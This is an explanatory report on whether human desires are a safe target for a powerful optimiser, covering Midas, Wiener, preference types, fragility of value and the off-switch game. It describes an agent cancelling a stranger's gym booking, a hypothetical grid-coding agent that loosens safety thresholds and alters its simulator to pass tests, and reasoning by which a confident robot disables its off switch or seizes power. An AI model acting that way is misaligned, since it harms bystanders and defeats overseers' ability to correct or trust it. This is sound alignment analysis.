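# Whether human desires are a safe target for a powerful optimiser

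## What the question asks

An optimiser is a system that searches possible actions for the one that scores highest on some target. A powerful optimiser searches very widely and can carry out the action it finds. Engineers who worry about such systems mostly ask how to make the machine's target match human desires. A prior question is whether those desires would be a safe target at all. If a machine pursued them at full strength, would people be glad of the result?

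The usual illustration is King Midas. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses* (Brookes More's translation, 1922), the god Bacchus lets Midas choose a reward for returning the god's foster-father. Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold, and Bacchus agrees, though the choice grieves him. Midas tries out his gift on a twig, a stone, some wheat and an apple, and is overjoyed. But at dinner the bread stiffens in his hand and the wine turns to liquid gold in his mouth. Rich and starving, he hates what he had just been longing for. He admits his fault and begs for release, and Bacchus sends him to wash the power off in a river. Nobody dies in Ovid's telling, and the daughter who turns to gold comes from other versions, such as the one in Schneier and Raghavan's essay *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026).

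The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied tales of this kind to engineering. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener expected machines to carry out instructions as literally as the talisman. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making bottles he couldn't sell before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that had learned war from war games might win on points even if its country was destroyed. Wiener warned that when a machine acts too fast or too irrevocably for us to step in, we had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

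The advice to give a machine the purpose we really desire is sufficient only if a machine with that purpose would be safe. It may be, but Midas really did desire gold, and he suffered when his wish was granted.

### Weak search and strong search

In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine does the rest. How much the machine does depends on how strong its search is.

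Suppose a woman tells a software agent to get her into Tuesday evening's gym class, which is full. With a weak search, the agent looks at the booking page and reports that there are no places. With a somewhat stronger search, it also considers reloading the page every minute, all night, and taking any place that somebody gives up. With a still stronger search, it might write to the gym or find a type of membership that lets her skip the queue. Eventually the options include cancelling another member's booking, which scores as well as any honest method and works immediately. Schneier and Raghavan cite an agent that did this, in a case that became public in August 2026.

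The target stayed the same, and only the range of actions grew. The woman had left out a condition (don't take other people's places), but the omission was harmless as long as none of the actions available to the agent would break it. Wiener made the point more generally in a later book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He thought a partial view of human purposes had done little harm in the past because technical limits stopped people from acting on it thoroughly. Human impotence had "shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly". "Folly" presumably covers foolish aims as well as careless phrasing.

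A powerful optimiser also takes away the chance to change one's mind. Wiener observed that people ordinarily reach their goals in stages, comparing each stage with what they had expected and turning back if it disappoints. Midas had no such stages, and neither do the owners of a machine that gives them nothing to inspect until it has finished. They find out what they asked for only when they get it.

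### One smoker, three preferences

In this report, a desire is a state of wanting something to be so. A desire is satisfied when that thing comes about, whether or not the person then feels satisfied. The question is worth discussing largely because the two don't always go together. A preference is a desire for one thing over another.

A woman who smokes buys a packet every day when she could keep the money. Her choices suggest that she prefers the cigarettes, and this is her revealed preference. If a doctor asks, she says that she wants to stop, and this is her stated preference. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) reports that of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022, 67.7% wanted to quit and 53.3% tried to. According to the US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP), only 11.4% of adult smokers in 2024 had recently and successfully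 stopped.

Her reflective preference is what she would want after full information and careful thought. It may differ from both what she buys and what she says she wants. She might have her facts wrong. *Use of vapes and other novel tobacco and nicotine products among adults*, a report by the anti-tobacco charity ASH, cites a 2026 survey in which 52% of British adults who smoke believed that vaping is at least as harmful as smoking. ASH classes this belief as a misconception. If she were better informed, she might want to switch to a vape and keep the nicotine. Or she might realise that she smoked mostly to get out of the office, and want a less miserable job. She might also still want to smoke after learning all the facts.

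A weak assistant would treat her much the same whichever of these preferences it aimed at, but a powerful optimiser would treat her differently. If it aimed at her revealed preference, it would deliver cheap cigarettes of her favourite brand to her door before she ran out. If it aimed at her stated preference, it would stop her from buying a cigarette anywhere in town, even on the night she changed her mind. If it aimed at her reflective preference, its actions would depend on a prediction about a hypothetical version of her who had all the facts and unlimited time to think.

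Even revealed preference, which looks like the most solid of the three because choices are observable, takes interpretation. In Russell's example, a chess player blunders and loses, and a machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the player wanted to lose. How to learn a preference is therefore a separate problem from which preference to learn, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) sorts some of the research on AI objectives by the same distinction.

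### A bad copy and a bad desire

Wiener described magic as granting requests literally. A wisher may not get what he meant, or he may get exactly what he meant and find that he should have wished for something else. Stories about wishes generally treat these two failures as one.

In "The Monkey's Paw", the talisman has an incomplete copy of what the man wants. He wants £200 and a living son but mentions only the money, and he would have been content if the talisman had read his whole mind. The gym booking is the same kind of case. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) notes that an AI system could end up with a goal other than the one its designers specified, which is, for practical purposes, the same problem. The remedy in all these cases is to give the system a better copy of what people want.

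In the other failure, the optimiser has an accurate copy of our desires, but we still reject the result. Improving the copy would not help, because the problem is in the desires themselves.

The story of Midas has been used to illustrate both badly worded wishes and desires that better wording would not fix. Schneier and Raghavan read it as a story about language, in which the gods did not cheat Midas but he could not list in advance all the restrictions on his wish. In the *Politics*, Aristotle uses it to criticise the wish itself, asking how coin can be wealth if a man may have plenty of it and die of hunger. He thinks people pile up money without limit because they are intent on living rather than on living well, and because their limitless desires make them want limitless means of satisfying them.

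One can test which reading is right by imagining that Midas's wish exempts food, drink and relatives, and has an off switch. If he then lives happily with his gold, the fault was in the original wish, which copied his desire badly. If he gets exactly what he wanted and comes to loathe it, the fault was in the desire. Ovid's Midas does abhor riches afterwards and goes to live in the woods, which slightly favours Aristotle, though perhaps he abhors them only because he nearly starved.

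The claim that our desires are safe and only the copies fail risks being true by definition, and therefore uninteresting, because someone can always redescribe a bad desire as a bad copy of a deeper one. They could say that Midas really wanted to be happy and mistakenly thought gold would make him so, which means the machine had the wrong target after all. To avoid this, we have to specify in advance which kind of preference the machine is supposed to copy. A machine that keeps a smoker who wants to quit supplied with cigarettes has a perfect copy of her revealed preference but a terrible copy of her reflective one. The claim is therefore different for each kind of preference, and it could well be false of revealed preferences and true of reflective ones.

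In real cases, it can be hard to tell whether an optimiser had a poor measure of human desires or whether the desires themselves were bad. According to an article in *Quanta Magazine*, YouTube's recommendation system was built to maximise viewing time and came to suggest more and more extreme videos. If viewing time is treated as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what viewers want, then the problem was a poor proxy. But the article also notes that the system was picking up on impulses that nearly everybody has. Its question "What if we all are kind of bad?" raises the possibility that the desires themselves may be at fault.

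### What it means to reject a result

"Reject" can mean at least three things. A person may regret the result and wish she had chosen differently. She may want to undo it, as Midas wanted to be rid of his golden touch. Russell remarks that when a genie grants three wishes, the third is always to undo the first two. Or she may judge the result bad after informed, unhurried reflection, even if she is comfortable living with it.

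People can regret something, want to stop or undo it, or disapprove of it on reflection, and these responses don't always occur together. A man may regret emigrating but refuse to go home because his children have grown up in the new country. A patient may wish an operation undone in the first week and later be grateful for it. Someone who watches short videos every evening may feel no regret and no urge to stop, yet call the year a waste when a friend makes her think about it. Reflective disapproval seems the most serious of the three, but it is also the hardest to observe, and surveys mostly measure the other two.

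People's silence does not show that they approve, because their preferences change with experience. Russell points out that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, much as propaganda does, and people moulded in this way would reject nothing. In the *Quanta Magazine* article, he suggests that machines should also learn our "meta-preferences", our views on which ways of changing our preferences are acceptable. Whether an outcome is rejected also depends on who is judging it, since the woman in the gym class may be delighted while the member whose booking vanished is not.

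Most results that people reject are disappointments rather than catastrophes, so a catastrophe needs a stricter definition. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines it formally using two baselines, both measured by the designer's true preferences.

- The "contemporary value", V₀, is the best expected score available to a machine whose behaviour reflects no information about its surroundings or about those preferences. Such a machine is useless and harmless, so V₀ roughly measures the world as it was before anyone switched the machine on.
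- The "primordial value", Vₚ, is the best expected score when a machine knows its surroundings perfectly and maximises a target that contains no information about what anybody wants. In the situations the definition is meant for, Vₚ lies far below V₀.

Performance is catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold set in advance. The threshold can be anywhere from Vₚ + σₚ/2 to V₀, where σₚ is the standard deviation of the true score under that arbitrary target. Roughly, a catastrophe leaves us worse off than if we had left the machine alone, by enough to fall below the threshold.

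Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and writing code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. A capable agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an idle agent would have left the grid as its human operators run it, and one that acted at random would probably have caused only minor disruptions.

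This definition has two gaps when used to judge human desires. First, it does not require permanence. Midas suffered no catastrophe in the end, because Bacchus could annul the gift, and the Future of Life Institute quotes Russell on the "potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. It seems sensible to reserve "catastrophe" for results that are both far worse than inaction and beyond repair. Second, the definition measures results by the designer's own preferences, so a machine with a perfect copy of them gets the highest score attainable and cannot produce a catastrophe, however people feel afterwards. It therefore covers errors in the copy but not faults in the desires themselves. Identifying those faults requires measuring the result against something else, such as the person's later verdict, her reflective verdict, or a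 standard that does not depend on what she wants.

### Five views, and where they divide

The disagreement over that yardstick, and over how much can go wrong, produces five views.

One view holds that only faulty copies of our desires are dangerous. Russell comes close to it when he writes that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly. A second holds that the desires themselves are dangerous, because evolution fitted them to conditions that no longer exist (evolutionary mismatch). A third holds that getting what we want is good for us on the whole, and that the regrets are real but tolerable. A fourth would make the target what we would want after reflection, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more, thought better and had grown closer together.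 A fifth would use a standard independent of desire. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes competence, within the bounds of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

The five views overlap. Kazeev and Phan adopt their outside standard partly because they think human values formed under pressure for short-term survival and tribal cohesion, which is the second view's premise. And someone who holds the first view about reflective preferences is already close to the fourth.

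Much of the disagreement depends on three points, one theoretical and two factual. The theoretical one is a mathematical question about what happens to a goal when a strong optimiser pursues an imperfect measure of it. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody pursues the measure itself. It is a problem for every view that requires writing a target down, including views that use a reflective or external standard.

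The historical question is whether people endorse the results of technologies that gave them what they demanded. Widespread regret would count against the view that satisfying our desires is good for us on the whole. If few people regret the results, that would be evidence against the view that evolved desires are unsafe, unless its defenders can show that the technology also changed what people were willing to complain about.

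Developers already train some AI systems to optimise for human approval. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of users who prefer flattery to truth. If these users would disown that preference after a moment's thought, their ratings misrepresented what they want, but if they would stand by it, the ratings were accurate and the problem is the desire itself.

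## The view that our desires are safe and only the copy fails

People who think the danger lies only in a machine's copy of our desires can accept the story of Midas. He turns against his gold because he also cares about eating and drinking, which his wish left out. On this view, anyone who recoils from what a machine has produced likewise does so because it damages something she values. A machine with a complete copy of her values would have foreseen her objection and acted differently, so her desires are a safe target as long as the machine has all of them. But people have a great many desires, and leaving out one may be enough to ruin the result.

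### A wish and a gas main

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. A user who chooses heads and tosses a coin will see heads. The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset, which makes outcomes with lower reset probabilities more likely. If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails 1%, the odds of tails go from 1:1 to 99:1. The Pump is a minimal optimiser that can select any physically possible outcome, but it has no mind and doesn't understand English.

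The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is inside. He holds up her photograph so that the scanners can find her, and sets the Pump to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The Pump also has a button for users who regret a wish, and pressing it makes a reset almost certain. As the user reaches for it, a flaming beam falls on him. The button doesn't protect him from this outcome, because a dead user leaves it unpressed just as a contented one does.

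He could try forbidding explosions, but then his mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each rule excludes one bad outcome and leaves the others possible. People tend not to notice the others, because they never seriously consider plans they would find appalling. Yudkowsky compares them to some early biologists who thought that selection for small populations would produce animals that held back from breeding, because they considered only solutions they would have used themselves. When experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, the animals became cannibals and ate immature females especially.

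Yudkowsky's main point is that a wish leaves out a great deal of information. The user wanted his mother alive, and also unburned and not traumatised. He would accept the death of the family dog if that saved her, but he would rather the dog lived. He makes these judgements when he pictures an outcome rather than keeping them as a list, so to put them all in the wish he would have to record his verdict on every path that events might take. Yudkowsky measures the information in these judgements by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce them all. That program is finite, because a brain is finite, but far longer than an instruction to maximise a distance. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

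A genie that had the whole of human morality would need no detailed wishes. One could say to it, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for." Because of the word "should", Yudkowsky's argument supports only a genie that copies the standards by which people would judge a wish, which is close to a reflective preference. He does not claim that a machine could safely maximise what people buy or ask for.

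### Machines that know what we mean

If someone asks a modern chatbot how to get their mother out of a burning building, it won't suggest blowing up the gas main. Some readers have concluded from this that the problem in the essay turned out to be easy.

Yudkowsky rejects this reading. In a preface dated May 2024, he complains that people are misrepresenting the essay as evidence that he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit he co-founded, expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He points out that his example isn't about an AI. The complexity of human values matters because we would have to get a machine to pursue them, and a machine could predict every judgement we make without any of those judgements affecting what it optimises.

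Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), had already tried to separate these issues. He agrees that MIRI never expected advanced AI to lack understanding, but he distinguishes two further tasks. The first is to produce a function that rates outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person would, in a form that people can consult and could in principle connect to a machine. The second is to make a machine pursue what the function rates highly. Barnett argues that MIRI expected both to be hard, and cites a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

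GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users meant. Barnett took this as evidence that the first task is easier than MIRI had supposed. He didn't say that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he left the second task open. A year later, he restated the point more simply, saying that many people who wrote about AI safety around 2015 expected a general AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, and that language models don't usually treat instructions that way.

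Barnett and Yudkowsky can both be right. A wish leaves out a huge amount of information, but a model trained on a large part of what people have written has learned much of it, so nobody has to write it out. This helps if the only problem is copying our desires accurately, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will use that information. For example, the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking in 2026 could presumably have predicted, if asked, that the stranger would mind.

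Barnett's standard is also modest. A function that matches an average person's judgement on ordinary questions might still fail on the strange outcomes that a powerful optimiser would consider, and the optimiser would pick whichever outcome scored highest, even if that score was mistaken. Some of the dispute is about what "human values" means. A language model can report them tolerably well if they are what people say when asked, but if they are what people would conclude after ideal reflection, its answers describe only where that reflection would start.

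### A future that lacks only boredom

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) holds that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality in detail, together with our "metamorals", roughly the standards by which we revise our morality. If so, human values differ from most complex things, which can usually survive the loss of a small part, and a copy of them that was 99% accurate might produce a future much less than 99% as good.

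His main example is boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except this one, which finds a single highly optimised experience and replays it forever. Suppose the best possible experience scores 100 and the next best scores 99. A human being would want both, and thousands of others. But a maximiser with no term for repetition loses a point whenever it chooses the second, so it never does. The experience it repeats might be full of love, beauty and discovery, since the mind values all of those, but the future is still worthless, or nearly so, because that one value is missing.

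Yudkowsky gives two more examples. A mind that valued our favourite feelings, but not the things they are about, would feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that valued everything except subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he says he doesn't know whether this is possible. Elsewhere he compares values to a telephone number, since dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

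Yudkowsky claims that more than one human value is essential, but not that every value is. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities he would put first, and says that losing any of them would lose most of the future's expected value. He adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few, we might want to be friends with it. This softens the claim somewhat, because if a handful of values account for most of what makes a future good, a copy that got those right and many details wrong might still produce a good future.

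One objection is that an intelligent machine would acquire something like boredom anyway, because trying new things teaches it facts that may help with almost any goal. Yudkowsky replies that the typical maximiser would explore only as much as was efficient, and would then spend most of its time on the best option it had found. In people, evolution turned exploration from a useful strategy into something we want for its own sake, even when it teaches us nothing useful. This seems right, but it means that the case for copying boredom rests on the fact that we care about it, which won't satisfy someone who distrusts what evolution made us care about.

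### How fragile, and under what conditions

The researcher Katja Grace doubts that one small error would cause us to lose everything. In the usual examples, somebody writes a description of human values and forgets consciousness or boredom. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting that it has nostrils. A machine that learns from many examples of faces will learn them imperfectly, but it is unlikely to leave out the nostrils. Learned values might likewise be slightly wrong without being disastrously wrong.

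The analogy has a weakness. A system that has learned what faces look like does well when it produces a typical one, but it can do much worse when someone searches for the image it responds to most strongly. When researchers adjusted images to make parts of a neural network respond as strongly as possible, they often got noise and meaningless patterns that the network scored very highly. An optimiser with a learned idea of a good future might be more like that search than like a request for a typical face.

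Grace also argues that the usual story assumes a sudden takeover, after which the machine's values never change. If AI systems instead gained influence gradually, and people could still modify or replace them, the result would depend on how quickly people corrected errors compared with how quickly the systems gained influence. Laws and social pressure already restrain corporations and political processes that diverge from what most people value. By the time any machine's values became permanent, they might be good enough to give us a future we would call wonderful, even if it wasn't the best one available. This argument is stronger than the comparison with faces and doesn't depend on it. It can fail only if correction is too slow, and whether it is too slow is a factual question.

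Alex Turner, an AI researcher who reviewed the exchange, thought that many of the people in it were arguing about different claims. Fragility, he says, is how much worse the outcome gets, by human standards, when someone slightly changes a powerful system's goals, and that depends on the circumstances. The pessimistic story rests on an unstated assumption that someone will give the description of our values to a maximiser and run it. A quantiliser, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary actions, might do far less damage with the same flawed description. Two people who agree completely about human values can therefore still disagree about whether value is fragile, because one expects a single all-powerful maximiser and the other expects many limited systems that people monitor.

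"Slightly wrong" is also vague unless we specify how to measure the error. Two descriptions that seem almost identical to us might differ greatly in a machine's representation of the world. If a copy were close to our values in every possible situation, we would lose little by maximising it. The dangerous copies match our values in familiar situations but depart from them in unfamiliar ones.

Turner also fills a gap in the original argument, which is that a future nobody optimised for human values might still, by luck, contain some of what we value. He thinks this is unlikely because a decent world uses resources, and most other goals are better served by using them for something else.

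The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2024 version of the claim is that if two agents have slightly different values, a future intensely optimised for one of them will by default be worth little to the other. The claim is about pairs of values in general, and he sees exceptions to it. Someone who wants at least one paperclip will be perfectly happy in a world optimised by a machine that wants as many as possible. Someone who mainly wants there to be no suffering would accept a universe of paperclips, or of rocks. And an agent that cared even a little about what others wanted might set aside enough resources to give them a good life.

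Carlsmith suspects that the standard example of a paperclip maximiser makes fragility look more obvious than it is, because its goal is entirely different from human values rather than slightly different. The outcome is much less clear for a machine that tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but had a slightly skewed idea of each. Its behaviour might stay close to what we wanted unless it optimised very hard. Carlsmith is also unsure how much it would help if many agents with different values shared power. He has found no strong argument that a future divided among many agents would be good for someone whose values none of them shared, although people often expect sharing power to help.

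The fragility claim supports the idea that an AI would seize power less than people assume. If taking over were easy and safe, a machine might do it just to get the last 1% of what it wanted, even if it expected a human-run world to provide the other 99%. Fragility matters more when a takeover would be risky. Because it applies in both directions, the machine may expect our ideal future to be nearly worthless by its standards, which would give it much more to gain from taking the risk. But the claim is mainly about what happens to the world after a machine with the wrong values has taken control.

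The fragility argument also applies between people, which is awkward for the view that only the copy fails. Carlsmith notes that people's values might converge if everyone reflected properly. If they don't, and value is fragile, then even a perfect copy of one woman's reflective values is a slightly wrong copy of her neighbour's, and a future optimised for her would be worth little to him. "Our desires" would then be many targets, most of them bad for most people. Defenders of the view have to deny that value is so fragile, expect people's values to converge, or find a way of combining their desires that is itself safe.

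### A machine that asks

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell proposes a remedy that doesn't require anybody to write out a complete copy of our desires. Under its three principles, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell expects the uncertainty to make machines easier to control and more deferential.

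The learning part uses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes actions and looks for the score that would explain them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine is given the score and looks for actions that raise it. *Quanta Magazine* describes a two-armed robot in Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas that watched someone put a fork to the left of a plate. It needed a few more demonstrations to work out whether forks go to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table.

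The Outcome Pump treats a press of the regret button as a penalty, so it benefits from anything that prevents a press, including a falling beam. Russell's machine is deferential because it treats a press as evidence that the person thinks the plan is bad for her. Since the machine is trying to do what is good for her, disabling the button would throw away information it needs.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this into a small mathematical model. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to let it go ahead. Let U be the value of the action to the human, which the robot doesn't know, and let switching off be worth 0. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The robot's incentive to wait is then

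Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what the robot expects from waiting, and the second is the better of acting and switching off. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might be either.

Suppose a household robot could throw out the boxes in a widow's attic. The probability that they contain junk is 0.6, in which case clearing them is worth +10 to her. The probability that they contain letters she would miss is 0.4, in which case clearing them is worth −20. If the robot clears the boxes without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it asks, and she always judges correctly, it clears the junk and leaves the letters, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the robot should ask.

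But she may not remember what is in the boxes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, whatever they contain. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8, which still makes it the best choice, though not by much. If she is wrong half the time, asking is worth −1, and the robot should leave the boxes alone. Asking breaks even at an error rate of about 43%.

In that case, a bad judge just leaves the robot idle. The case where the robot is fairly confident is more worrying. Suppose it now puts the probability of junk at 0.9, so acting alone is worth 9 − 2 = 7.

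| How often she is wrong | Value of asking when junk has probability 0.6 | Best choice | Value of asking when junk has probability 0.9 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | Ask | 9 | Ask |
| 30% | 1.8 | Ask | 5.7 | Act without asking |
| 50% | −1 | Do nothing | 3.5 | Act without asking |

The confident robot should bypass a woman once she is wrong more than about 18% of the time. A woman who is wrong 30% of the time therefore loses her veto over it, though she keeps her veto over the uncertain robot. This leaves her better off on average if the robot's confidence is justified, but otherwise she loses her letters without a chance to object.

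Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, which is a rough measure of the human's judgement, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty and better human judgement both favour waiting, while a strong expectation that the action is good or bad counts against it. A robot that was certain of U would defer only to a human who never made mistakes. Sometimes we would want a robot not to defer to a fallible human. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

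Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem, because exaggerated doubts make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The model also treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. Russell's machine is supposed to learn from human behaviour in general, so it would have many other sources, and its reasons for deferring would weaken as it learned. That is harmless if what it has learned is correct. But the off switch matters most when the machine is confident and wrong, which is also when it has the least reason, by its own calculations, to leave the switch alone.

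So the remedy works only if people judge well and the machine knows how well they judge. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, doubts that people know their own values well enough to judge well in unfamiliar situations. To know how well people judge, the machine must tell their preferences from their mistakes. Russell, who gave the example of the blundering chess player, regards this as a major challenge, according to *Quanta Magazine*.

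### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what she wants. They model her as a reward function, R, which scores everything she might do according to what she wants, and a "planner", p, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes all her biases and blunders. Her behaviour is p(R), and a machine has to work out both p and R from that behaviour alone.

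They give the machine every advantage and assume that it can already predict what she would do in any situation. More observation would then tell it nothing new. Even so, every reward function fits her behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Take the woman from the first section who buys a packet of cigarettes every day. A sensible account might be that she wants to be healthy, enjoys smoking, and gives too much weight to the next ten minutes. But these accounts predict exactly the same purchases:

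- She wants nothing at all, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever she wants.
- She wants to do precisely what she does at each moment, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and she is perfectly irrational, so she always picks the action she likes least.

The paper's surprising result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, doesn't rule out these accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, as Yudkowsky did. Each of the three absurd accounts needs little more than a description of the woman's behaviour plus a line or two of code, so they are among the simplest that fit. The sensible account must also specify the size of each of her biases. Reversing both halves of the sensible account gives another of almost the same complexity, in which she wants the opposite of what we think and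 her planner reliably gets her the opposite of what she wants.

A machine that picked the wrong account of our desires could do great harm. Its regret is the gap between what it achieved and the best it could have achieved. Drawing on earlier work, Armstrong and Mindermann note that whatever the machine does, its regret would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

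Some of these claims are firmer than others. The proof that any reward function can fit is trivial, as the paper acknowledges. The results about simplicity depend on the programming language used to measure it, and hold only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense the paper defines. The paper conjectures that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, and supports this with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational and change their minds about it. The existence of the reversed twin doesn't depend on that conjecture, and is damaging enough by itself.

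In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand. Perhaps she wants to win money and infers from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and infers from his confident manner that he has the better cards. In this situation the two desires are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head might be able to tell which desire she had, if he knew what each part of it stood for. In practice we would watch how she behaved when she knew Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting her behaviour would already require many assumptions about her.

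People make these inferences about each other all the time, and often agree. So they must share assumptions about what human beings are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think a machine will need some too. They regard the result as "no reason for despair", because a few such assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data.

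People's judgements can help an AI distinguish their mistakes from their desires. Niekum's group showed a robot several demonstrations ranked from worse to better, and according to *Quanta Magazine* it learned to perform tasks far better than the demonstrators. The robot needed the ranking to identify which behaviour to treat as a failure, because the behaviour alone didn't show this. Language models are trained on countless remarks in which people call something a mistake or a weakness, which may be why they seem to understand us so well. But somebody still has to decide that these remarks are evidence about what people want, and whose remarks to trust when they conflict. Asking a smoker whether her smoking is a mistake won't always settle the matter, since people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

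The view that our desires are safe depends on separating what we want from what we do by mistake. Whether a machine that keeps a smoker supplied has copied her desires well depends on whether she wants to smoke or smokes by mistake, and her behaviour doesn't show which. The assumption used to settle this also determines how much say she keeps, because a machine that regards a person as irrational can often serve her supposed preferences better by overruling her. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument that a helpful robot should not blindly obey an irrational human.

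## The view that evolved desires are themselves unsafe

Some writers distrust human desires themselves. They would think a powerful optimiser dangerous even if it could tell preferences from mistakes and had copied everything a person wants, each desire at its proper strength. Those desires evolved under conditions that have mostly disappeared, and the optimiser would satisfy them in ways our ancestors never encountered.

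### A cue without its benefit

Genes spread when the bodies that carry them leave more descendants. But an animal can't see how many descendants an action will bring, so a desire for descendants would have given it little guidance from hour to hour. It can see, smell and taste things that went along with survival and reproduction where its ancestors lived. Ripe fruit is sweet, and ancestors who liked sweet things got more energy. Those drawn to new things found water, and those who cared about their standing in the group got more help and better mates. Selection left people with desires for sweetness, novelty and status, which they can have without knowing or caring how those desires helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

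As long as the cue and the benefit occur together, it doesn't matter which one an animal wants. Technology can supply the cue without the benefit. Saccharin is sweet but contains almost no energy. An endless feed of videos is always new but teaches little, and a follower count can rise as esteem would, even if none of the followers would do the user a favour. The desire remains as strong as before, or becomes stronger if the artificial cue exceeds anything in nature. When this does harm, it is a case of evolutionary mismatch.

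A powerful optimiser would tend to seek out cases where satisfying a desire doesn't provide the benefit the desire evolved to secure. If its target is how strongly a food appeals to someone's taste for sweetness, the food's energy adds nothing to the score. Providing that energy would use resources that could make the food sweeter, so the best-scoring option will probably leave it out.

Separating a cue from the benefit it evolved to track is bad only if people wanted the benefit too, or if pursuing the cue makes them lose something else they care about. Contraception separates sex from reproduction about as thoroughly as saccharin separates sweetness from energy, and most people who use it are glad of it. Those who think that only faulty copies of human desires are dangerous can therefore reply that a complete copy of a woman's desires would include her wish to stay healthy as well as her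 sweet tooth. To answer them, someone who distrusts evolved desires has to show that the judgements we would use to overrule the sweet tooth are unreliable too.

### The gull chick and the knitting needle

The best-known evidence that an artificial object can trigger an evolved response more strongly than the natural one comes from gulls. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. Around 1950, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague A. C. Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks altered model heads and counted the pecks. A long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip drew the most pecks, though it looked very little like a gull. Tinbergen called such an object a supernormal stimulus. He and his students also found that some small songbirds, which lay pale blue eggs with grey dapples, preferred to sit on a bright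 blue dummy egg with black polka dots, even though it was so big that they kept sliding off.

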